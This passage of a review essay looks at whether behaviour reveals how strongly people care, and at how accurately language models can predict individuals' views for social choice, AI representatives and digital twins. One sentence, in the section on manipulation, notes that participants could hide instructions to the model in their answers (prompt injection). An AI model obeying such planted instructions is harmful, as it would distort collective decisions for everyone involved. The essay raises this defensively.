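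Dividing each payment by income would roughly restore the two-to-one ratio. But whoever runs the decision would have to know everyone's income and assume that utility is logarithmic. Two people on the same salary can also value $200 very differently if one has savings and the other has three children and a debt.

### Training language models on dollar amounts

To train language models, Whitfill and Slocum collected data on stated willingness to pay. They start from a proof that no training method using only judgments about which answer is better can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most would produce identical data.

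Five labelers compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers and said how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. They put a high value on the difference in one pair where the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. They put a low value on it in another pair, where both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal.

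In the first experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could be asked which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on dollar amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because a method was also counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent.) In a simulation where a scoring program stood in for people, training on the size of each preference produced a model with a 50% higher average score.

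The results from full training on the real data were more mixed. The two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with dollar amounts and 51.1% without. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the labeler's willingness to pay, the dollar method scored higher, 56.7% to 52.8%. On questions of style it scored lower, 55.6% to 66.7%. One would hope for roughly this pattern from a method that gives more weight to important cases, though it remains open whether style matters so little.

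Whitfill and Slocum interpret the goal as a single preference, the developer's, so this experiment wasn't about weighing one person against another. They also assume that a dollar is worth the same no matter how many a person has. To make the labelers' amounts comparable, they suggest dividing each person's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This removes differences in income, but also real differences in how strongly people care. Someone who cares deeply about everything ends up with the same spread as someone who hardly cares about anything.

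Whitfill and Slocum's labelers never paid the amounts they named, so the dataset lacks the main advantage of behavioural data. People tend to name larger sums when they don't have to pay them, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite two meta-analyses of this bias and say that collecting real money would be ideal.

If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, a group decision would come out the same, but uneven exaggeration could change it. With equal incomes, the sixty could beat the forty if they overstated their payments by a factor more than twice as large as the forty's.

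### Testing engagement against what users say

Cavaillé and colleagues judged people's words by their actions, and Milli and colleagues did the reverse. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each user, based on predicted engagement. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

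Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the list's political tweets (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75) and left readers angrier (0.37). Yet Twitter had found in experiments that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose what they saw. An AI that inferred what people want from the time they spent would be wrong about political tweets, at least by users' own account.

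What people say they want could be wrong too. They may say they want calm political discussion because they think they should, and no third measure shows which answer is true. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what the person had said they wanted, the result was less angry, but it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and about as much hostility towards that side as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a full ranking by stated preferences might look different. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

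Some kinds of behaviour seem to be better guides than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of the same platform, now called X, in autumn 2024. They asked these users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended not to (−0.15).

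People's likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. X's algorithm reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. So a system can measure the strength of a reaction correctly and still get its direction wrong. The engagement data covered only 961 events from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

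Neither audit refutes the argument that sacrifices reveal how much people care, because a click or a reply involves almost no sacrifice. But this is a problem for the case for behaviour, because the records an AI could read in bulk are mostly of such small actions, while the larger sacrifices that deserve more trust are rare.

### What a choice leaves unsaid

The econometrician Charles Manski has long argued that observed choices give less information than they seem to. The argument in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) starts with a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what each option would bring. When that person picks an option, an observer learns only that they like it at least as much as the others on offer. The choice doesn't show how they would rank the other options, let alone how much they prefer one to another.

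Suppose a woman drives to work in a town without buses. Her choice shows that she prefers driving to walking or staying at home. It doesn't show whether she would take a bus, which the town needs to know when deciding whether to start a bus service. An AI could estimate this by assuming that she resembles people in towns with buses, or that her utility depends on cost and travel time in some fixed way. The estimate would then come from the assumption as much as from her driving. Manski and Mullahy write that determining a population's utilities from observed choices takes unrealistically strong assumptions, and that weaker, more believable ones usually leave a wide range of possible answers.

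The logit model is an assumption of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum found that their labelers' dollar amounts clustered more tightly around the middle, with fewer extreme values, than the model implies.

Manski and Mullahy would rather ask people what they would choose in hypothetical situations, because researchers can then ask about options that don't exist yet. They accept that the answers may not match real choices, particularly when the question leaves out details that people would know in real life. Manski's remedy is to ask people how likely they think they would be to choose each option.

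Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, adds that private choices can fail to reveal people's preferences about society, which matters especially for collective decisions. Suppose a man's utility (here, everything he favours, including for other people) has two parts, one for his own comfort and one for how equal society is. Hiring a tutor for his daughter has no noticeable effect on equality among millions of families, so only the first part affects his decision. He hires the tutor, as would a man who cared nothing about equality. But if he were setting education policy for everyone, he might give up some of his own advantage so that every child could have a tutor. An AI that had read all his receipts would have no evidence of that preference, however strong it was.

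### Habit, constraint and being watched

Habit can make a weak preference look strong. Someone who has bought the same newspaper every day for thirty years may barely care about it any more, but they still choose it every time and without hesitation. The logit model would estimate a strong preference from their consistency, and a response-time model would do the same from their speed. Because the two signals would agree, checking one against the other wouldn't reveal the mistake.

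Constraints can make people look as if they care less than they do. A care worker on night shifts can't attend the planning meeting, and a family with no spare money can't donate to save its local library. Their attendance and donation records would look the same as those of people who weren't interested. People who have been deprived for a long time may also come to want less.

The last difficulty is that people may change their behaviour once they know it counts. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter users may already have learned to write the kind of tweet the algorithm rewards. If a city announced that quick answers and long visits to its consultation page would count as signs of intensity, residents could answer quickly and leave the page open all day. If they all did, these signals would be no better than a plain agreement scale on which everyone ticks "a great deal".

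Costly actions would be more reliable signals, because most people wouldn't give away $500 for slightly more say in one decision. But those who can easily spare the money might, and a campaign with rich backers could repay its supporters. People might also change their everyday behavior, for example by taking a bus they don't need so that the route counts as popular. An operator could avoid much of this by keeping the scoring rule secret, but then people wouldn't know which of their actions affected the decision.

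## The case for predicting intensity with a language model

The care worker whose night shifts keep her from the planning meeting could spend half an hour on her day off telling a language model what she thinks about her town. The model could then predict how she would answer later questions and how strongly she would feel about them. She wouldn't need to fill in a form for every decision, or give up time or money to prove that she cared.

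AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, argues for something like this because a few issues decide elections, and the winners have to guess what voters want on the rest. Voters could decide more questions directly, but voter guides often run to several dense pages per question, and few people would have time to read that much on hundreds of questions. Turnout is also often lower among poorer and less motivated people. If everyone had a model that could predict their views and asked them only when its prediction was uncertain, people who lack the time or confidence to take part could have a say in far more decisions.

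Prediction can also deal with options that don't exist yet. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz et al., 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break. A compromise might have had much more support. A language model can write a hundred compromises in a few minutes, but no one will want to rate them all. Because they are new, there are also no payments, donations or hesitations from which to infer people's preferences. The only practical way to find the promising ones is to predict what people would think of them.

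### How generative social choice works

Fish and colleagues wanted to summarise a large group's opinions in a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the group. Their procedure uses a language model for two tasks.

The model's first job is to predict how one person would rate one statement, which is called a discriminative query. The rating is the person's utility, which here means how accurately and completely the statement captures their view. In the version tested, participants answered four open questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated five sample statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") and explained each rating. OpenAI's GPT-4o received all of this, followed by a new statement, and predicted the person's rating of it.

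Before a language model produces a word or number, it assigns a probability to each candidate. Fish and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the possible ratings. If the model gives a 20% chance to a rating of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the predicted rating is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1.

The second job is to write new statements. In a generative query, the model is given a group of people and a number, and is asked to write the statement that at least that many of them would rate as highly as possible. If the number is the whole group, the result is a lowest common denominator. If it is one, the statement may suit one person perfectly and nobody else.

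The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. Suppose ten people need a slate of two statements, so each statement should speak for five people. The model has written three candidates and predicted everyone's ratings:

| Statement | Predicted ratings, highest first | Fifth-highest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Y | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 40 |
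| Z | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 27 |

Each statement has to satisfy five people, so the procedure compares the statements' fifth-highest ratings and picks X, which has the highest. It assigns X to the five people who rate it highest, then looks for a statement that suits the other five. Computer scientists call this kind of method greedy because it takes the best choice available at each step and never revises earlier choices.

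Fish and colleagues prove that if the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would never leave out a large group whose members agree, a property they call balanced justified representation. In the example, a large group means at least five people. The slate would leave out five people if they would all rate some statement at 5 or higher, but each of them ended up with a statement they rate below 5.

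This can't happen because all five are still waiting when the procedure first assigns a statement to one of them, so a statement with a fifth-highest rating of at least 5 is available. The procedure must pick that statement or one at least as good, so the person it assigns rates their statement at 5 or higher. The guarantee covers only that first person, and the other four could still end up with something worse.

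A perfect generative query would also have to take in what every participant wrote, which no model can do for a whole country. Fish and colleagues show that reading people in small batches can fail. With 100 participants and five statements, no procedure can guarantee the result if the model considers only 16 people at a time. Their proof uses contrived populations, in which every small batch has a favourite statement that hardly anyone else likes. If people's opinions have more structure, for example because they differ mainly on religion and economics, a random sample of participants is enough, and it doesn't need to grow with the population.

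### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues ran their pilot on 8 and 9 August 2024, for a later version of the paper. They recruited 100 US residents who reflected the population in gender and 2020 vote. Participants took a median of 26 minutes, and the predictions were based on their long written answers.

The researchers tested the predictions by hiding each person's rating of one sample statement and having the model predict it from everything else. They did this for all five statements, for a total of 500 predictions. The average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It rarely got the order wrong when the ratings were more than one step apart.

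The model correctly ordered 83.3% of the pairs in which two different people rated the same statement. This figure is the most relevant to the procedure, which has to determine who likes a statement most before assigning anyone to it.

Writing statements was harder because GPT-4o was poor at working out which participants might agree with each other. The researchers therefore had it score each participant on 50 points taken from people's answers, and used standard clustering methods to group people with similar scores. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group, and the researchers used its own predictions to choose the best one.

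In a side test with random groups of four, the researchers compared a generated statement with the four that the members had written themselves. They scored each statement by the lowest rating the model predicted any member would give it. The generated statement beat all four 61.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than the others. But the participants never read the generated statements.

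Of the five statements on the final slate, three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 US residents rated these statements and five from a comparison slate, which GPT-4o had written in one go after reading all the original answers. For each slate, the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. On the final slate, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one gave a rating below "well". On the comparison slate, the figures were 78 and three.

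The 84 shows that five statements could cover the range of opinion well. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts individuals, because the new participants rated the statements themselves and the matching used those ratings. A single prompt did nearly as well, so much of the result may be due to GPT-4o rather than the procedure.

The procedure's advantage was a little clearer in a check for neglected groups. Fish and colleagues looked for groups whose members would all give the same statement from the other slate a high rating that none of them gave the statement from their own slate. The largest such group had five members for the main slate and nine for the comparison slate, and a group would need 20 to breach the guarantee. Newer models now outperform GPT-4o, and Fish and colleagues expect the method to improve with them, because the proofs don't depend on any particular model.

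### Why the pilot doesn't support weighted sums

In the table of ten people, Y has the highest total and would win if the procedure added up ratings. If "exceptionally" counted as 60 instead of 6, the totals would be 139 for X, 40 for Y and 243 for Z, so Z would win instead. The procedure would still pick X, because the fifth-highest ratings would still be 5 for X, 4 for Y and 3 for Z. It uses only the order of the ratings across people, so a model could do this job perfectly while getting the size of every gap between ratings wrong. The numbers do matter slightly at an earlier stage, when the model's probabilities are averaged.

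In the weighted count of sixty people against forty, by contrast, the result depends on how much more the forty care. A model could correctly predict that each of the forty cares more than each of the sixty but underestimate the difference, and the wrong side would then win.

The ratings in the pilot also measured how well a statement captured someone's view, not how much they cared about the issue. A person with a mild opinion could honestly give a 6 to a statement that expressed it well. If the hundred people used this method to write a slate of five statements, and everyone within each camp agreed, the sixty would get three statements and the forty would get two, however strongly the forty felt. The pilot is good evidence that a model can help represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, but it does not support adding up predicted intensities.

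### Allowing for bad predictions

The original proofs assumed perfect predictions, which no model makes. In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel that shares its main title with the original, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If no predicted rating is off by more than *β* points, and the utility of the statements the model writes falls short by at most *δ* points, the guarantee weakens by 2*β* + *δ* points.

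If *β* is 1 and *δ* is 0, for example, a large group whose members would all rate some statement at 5 is guaranteed only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate at 3 or higher. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee more in the worst case. If the model misses popular statements and finds only ones with half the support of the best, a group has to be twice as large for the guarantee to protect it. In simulations with random errors, the slates did much better than the worst case.

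Boehmer and colleagues also built a system called PROSE, which needs only some text about each person and a word limit for the whole slate. More common opinions get more of the words. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE scored higher on average than all four alternatives on every dataset.

However, a separate GPT-4o prompt, rather than the patients and residents themselves, estimated how satisfied each person would be on a scale from 1 to 6. On reviews of an obesity drug, PROSE scored 3.39, and a slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

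Boehmer and colleagues also report that this prompt's scores had a fairly low correlation with PROSE's predictions, which they present as a sign that the test was independent. But both prompts were meant to predict the same people's opinions, so a low correlation also suggests that at least one of them predicted those opinions badly. Boehmer and colleagues say their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

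### What makes a good AI representative

Generative social choice combines predictions about many people into one text, while an AI representative takes part in decisions for one person and could do so for years. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that testing whether a representative says exactly what the person would have said is both too strict and too weak. Many differences in wording don't affect the decision, but small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

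By their own criterion, a representative is good if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present, or one equally good on average for everyone involved. They measure how far a representative falls short by the largest difference in results across a range of possible decision procedures.

Jarrett and colleagues applied this idea to groups of three to five people in the UK discussing questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person writes an opinion, a language model drafts a consensus statement, each person criticises the draft, and the model revises it. A representative could write a person's opinion, criticism or both. They trained language models on data from earlier discussions of this kind and concluded that making representatives this way is feasible.

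The criterion shows how accurate an estimate of intensity has to be. In a plain majority vote among the hundred people, representatives only need to get orientation right. In a weighted count, if the forty really care 3 times as much, their representatives can estimate 1.6 and B still wins. But if they really care 1.6 times as much, the much smaller error of estimating 1.4 changes the result.

The test also has a weakness in large groups. If the vote is sixty to forty, one person's representative could vote the wrong way without changing the outcome, and so pass the test while misrepresenting that person. Checking several decision procedures would reveal the error only if the person's vote was decisive in at least one of them.

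### Predicting Brazilians' choices

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), includes an early test of such predictions, which first appeared in a 2024 paper with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo. The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed volunteers two policies at a time and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices.

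The researchers trained six language models on data from a random half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The most accurate model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.68% of the choices correctly, and the next three predicted about 70%.

The researchers compared the models' predictions with a simple rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They split the choices into four kinds, by the participant's side and the candidate whose policy was involved. The six models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and kind of choice. They also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices correctly when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule can't be applied. The models therefore seem to detect priorities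 that can't be read from a party label.

Prediction helped most when few people had taken part. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. When the researchers added predicted choices for some of the others, this rose to about 75%. A town that hears from only a handful of residents might see a similar gain.

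But a model given only personal details makes the same prediction for everyone who shares them. It would predict identical priorities for two left-wing teachers of the same age and sex in the same city, even if one cared only about schools and the other only about crime. The test also measured only orientation, so the results don't show whether the model made its mistakes on the choices people cared about most.

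All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for people without one. This weakens the argument that prediction would help people who now go unheard. In some cases, a model gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. These models were small or early by today's standards. The thesis concludes that language models are not ready for use in full systems of this kind.

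### Voting for shareholders

Mutual funds pool investors' money and own shares in companies on their behalf. The shares carry votes on company policy, which the fund's managers usually cast without knowing what the investors want. Some funds now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but when Vanguard tried this, only 2% of eligible investors signed up. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative instead.

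One example is an investor who generally supports climate measures but makes an exception for the industry they work in. No ready-made voting policy is likely to fit this investor, and few people will read hundreds of proposals a year. An AI representative could learn the investor's views from multiple-choice and open questions, vote on their behalf, explain each vote, and accept corrections.

In the proposal, a language model estimates the probability that each investor would support a measure. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results. Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of voting yes at 45%, 90% and 80%. Support for the measure is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 63%. Fulay and colleagues also let the fund round each probability to a yes or a no first. Support then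 drops to 45%, because the largest investor counts as a no.

This weighted sum contains no estimate of how much anyone cares. The weights come from the fund's accounts, and someone with $100,000 invested may care less about a climate measure than someone with $1,000. The probabilities can't serve as intensities either, because they only measure how confidently the model predicts each investor's vote. An investor with a 90% chance of voting yes might be a predictable supporter with no strong feelings, while one with a 50% chance might be torn between two things they care about deeply.

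Fulay and colleagues haven't yet tested the proposal, and suggest comparing predictions with investors' real votes. They also warn that people who hand over their votes may stop paying attention. A deeper version of this worry, raised in AI Frontiers, is that people form their political preferences partly by discussing and voting, so a citizen whose proxy does everything may have fewer views left to represent. This matters less for small shareholders, most of whom don't vote now. Fulay and colleagues point out that a representative that explained its votes might even get some of them interested.

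### Will people be honest with their own representative?

Predictions also depend on what people choose to tell the model. If people expect the model to influence a decision, they have reasons to withhold information or exaggerate. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, to study withholding.

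In their model, two people each have a representative that starts by assuming the person has a typical preference. The more the person reveals, the closer the representative gets to what they really want. Revealing more takes effort, and perfect accuracy would take infinite effort. The decision is the average of what the two representatives ask for. Each person tries to limit both their effort and the square of the distance between the decision and what they want.

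Suppose two flatmates both want the heating at 21 °C, and their representatives set it, starting from a typical 18 °C. If revealing a preference takes as much effort as Chen and colleagues assume in their simulations, each flatmate saves effort by relying partly on the other, and reveals only enough to move their representative two-thirds of the way. Both representatives then ask for 20 °C, so the flat is a degree too cold even though the flatmates agree completely.

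If one flatmate wants 21 °C and the other 15 °C, each has more reason to speak up, because the other is pulling the temperature the wrong way. Both reveal enough to move their representatives eight-ninths of the way to their preferred temperatures, or about 20.7 °C and 15.3 °C. The average is 18 °C, the same as if they had taken part in person.

Chen and colleagues prove that these patterns hold more generally. People on opposite sides of the typical preference reveal more than people on the same side, and nobody reveals everything. Representatives never do better in total than people who take part directly, if the only measure is how far the decision is from what people want. They can still be worth using when taking part is a lot of work. For the flatmates who agree, a degree of discomfort counts as 1 and the effort of revealing as about 1.1, so representatives are the better choice if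 the effort of deciding in person counts as more than about 2.1 for each of them.

This partly answers the worry about honesty, because it suggests that conflict, where misrepresentation would do the most damage, gives people a reason to reveal more. But people in this model can only withhold information, not lie. If they could lie, the flatmate who wants 21 °C might claim to want 27 °C, so that the average with an honest opponent's 15 °C would be exactly 21 °C. The opponent could exaggerate in the other direction, and soon neither claim would reveal much about what either person wants. Representatives haven't solved this problem, which also exists with paper forms.

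Participants can manipulate generative social choice too. If six people like a statement that needs only five supporters, one of them can pretend to dislike it, let the others secure it, and still influence the next statement. Participants could also hide instructions to the model in their answers, which is called prompt injection. Fish and colleagues say their process needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions.

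The simplest way to lie about intensity is to tell the representative that every issue matters enormously. Giving the representative a fixed budget of credits might discourage this, as it does in quadratic voting, because people would want their representative to spend the credits on the issues they care about most.

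## How accurately models recover what people would say

Even if everyone is honest with their representative, its predictions still have to be accurate. Accuracy can mean that the model predicts which side each person is on, that it predicts a strength close to the one the person would have reported, or that it correctly ranks people by how much they care. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and ranking matters most for weighting votes.

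Suppose the hundred people rate how much they care on a scale from 0 to 6. The sixty who prefer A would each say 1, and the forty who prefer B would each say 3. One model predicts the average, 1.8, for everybody, which gives everyone the same weight. It is wrong by 0.8 for each of the sixty and 1.2 for each of the forty, an average of 0.96, or 16% of the length of the scale. Researchers often subtract this share from 1 and call the result accuracy, so the model scores 0.84. A second model predicts 2 for the sixty and 6 for the forty. It is wrong by 1.8 on average and scores only 0.70, even though its predictions have the forty caring three times as much as the sixty, which is correct.

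Correlation distinguishes the two models. For a single question, it measures whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers, and 1 is a perfect score. The second model scores 1, while the first has no defined correlation because its predictions never vary. But a model that predicted 2 for the sixty and 2.5 for the forty would also score 1, even though its predictions imply that the forty care only 1.25 times as much. So the predictions also need to be as spread out as people's real answers.

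### Nineteen studies of digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is probably the broadest test of digital twins so far. The researchers started with a panel of about 2,000 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. Between April and June 2025 they invited the panel back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't pick favorable outcomes afterwards.

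Each twin was the language model GPT-4.1, given the full text of one person's earlier answers. The twins were compared with the same model given only 14 demographic facts about the person, the same model given no information about the person, and random answers.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
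| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score as high as 0.629 because two numbers on the same short scale are rarely far apart. Most of the improvement over random answers comes from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. Demographics add 0.012, and the rest of the 500 answers add 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

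The correlations are more encouraging, because the long record helps tell people apart. Still, a correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The model with no personal information scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) Correlations also vary widely around this average. For how much people felt a lack of control, the long record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

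Other models didn't do better. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a copy of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the panel's answers. They also tried Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on psychology experiments. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

Part of the problem may be that the 500 answers contain too little relevant information. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given no one's answers to that question, yet they did as well as the statistical model did when trained on about 180 people's answers. This counts in favour of prediction, whose main attraction was that it could cover questions nobody had asked yet.

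### Five distortions

On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less from person to person than the people's answers did. This under-dispersion makes people look more alike than they are. Peng and colleagues see it as a sign of what they call insufficient individuation, meaning that the model's default answer influences every twin too strongly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from their person's answers but only 0.175 away from the answers the model gave with no personal information.

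The twins were even closer, at 0.132, to the model given only demographics. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping. Two people of the same age, income and party tend to get similar twins, whatever else they have said about themselves.

The predictions also showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education, as in the Brazilian test, and for people with higher incomes or moderate politics. Errors were therefore larger for the very liberal and the very conservative, who may well include many of the people who care most about political questions.

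The twins had ideological leanings that the people they modeled didn't share. They were more trusting of others, more willing to pay taxes for health care, and more relaxed about algorithms that screen job applicants. They were also hyper-rational, with near-perfect knowledge and fewer ordinary errors of judgment. They showed the well-known tendency to stick with a default option in a famous experiment, which was probably covered in the model's training data, but not in a new one.

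Correlations were lower on political outcomes and on questions where one answer is more respectable than the others, which is a bad sign for collective decisions. When one answer was more respectable, the twins seemed more likely than people to give it. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, says AI estimates of public opinion have similar faults. The estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree.

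### Two-hour interviews

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have since revised using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 US adults about their life story and views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played some games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

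The second round measures retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer both times. Accuracy on the General Social Survey here means the share of questions on which a prediction exactly matched the person's first answer.

| Source of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
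| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews could have been shorter. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so the care worker who could spare half an hour would lose little accuracy.

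Richer information also reduced most distortions by about half. With demographics alone, the simulated answers had 70% of the spread of real ones, and with the interview and surveys they had 87%. The gaps in accuracy by education and income shrank too. But the simulated people's attitudes still matched their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the real participants.

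Several of the researchers own stakes in companies that simulate people with AI. They say they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before those companies existed, but they made the revisions afterwards.

### Why the two studies look so different

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again, because a model can't be expected to predict people's answers better than they do themselves. The first version of the interview study reported 85% on this measure, and the new figures work out at about 92%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores about 75%, so it is more informative to measure improvement from there. The interview and surveys together cover about two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is still a substantial gain.

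Studies can also calculate correlations differently. As Peng and colleagues point out, the original interview study calculated them across questions for each participant, while they calculated theirs across participants for each question. Suppose most people in a town care a lot about clean water, somewhat about parks and very little about a new statue, and a model predicts 6, 4 and 2 for everyone. The correlation across the three questions is 0.99 for a resident who answers 7, 5 and 2, and 0.98 for one who answers 5, 4 and 2. Yet the model predicts 6 on water for both, so its predictions don't show which of them cares more about it.

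On personality, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 for simulations that knew only demographics, although their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average score. Simulations can achieve a high correlation by reproducing the pattern of traits that most people share, which may explain this result. With the interview and surveys, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell by more than a quarter, so the extra information helped to describe individuals.

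The questions also differed. Peng and colleagues used the panel's old answers to predict reactions to new material on unrelated topics, whereas Park and colleagues could use a person's answers to some survey questions about politics to predict their answers to others. Peng and colleagues worried that Park and colleagues' interviews might contain the answers to the test questions. Park and colleagues checked for this and removed 27 survey questions that were too close to an interview question. They estimate that the interviews still contain explicit answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten.

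An AI representative might have the same advantage if, like the model in the abortion pilot, it had already heard someone's views on the issues it would vote on. But new issues keep coming up. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their twins came within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The survey firm that published the paper has a commercial interest in human respondents. The figures are for overall poll results, so they don't show how well the twins ranked individuals.

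### Subtracting the average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how much of the twins' accuracy comes from knowing the average answer to each question. They split each answer into that average and the person's deviation from it. On four public datasets, including the one from the 19 studies, they compared the models with a rule that predicts the average of everyone else's answers. The rule was more accurate on all four. On an earlier test of the same panel's twins, the rule reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

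The comparison slightly favors the rule, because it needs other people's answers to the question and the models did not have them. Still, it shows that a high accuracy score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about the person. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. This share is small but real, since the figure for the 19 studies fell from 4.4% to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues paired each participant with the predictions made for someone else.

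They then divided the deviations using questions that the panel had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Random change accounted for 38.8% of the variation, and a lasting tendency to give higher or lower answers to everything accounted for 6.4%. The remaining 54.8% was lasting and specific to the question, as when someone cares unusually strongly about one issue but not the next. This part matters most for a system that weights votes issue by issue. The twins recovered only about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

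Models' predictions tend to vary less than people's answers, and correcting this under-dispersion can make the predictions less informative about how individuals differ. Training GPT-4.1 further on the panel's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the amount of question-specific variation it recovered fell by more than half. Zhang and Ma (2026) found in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that stretching predictions to match the distribution of people's answers to a personality test also lowered the correlations for individual questions.

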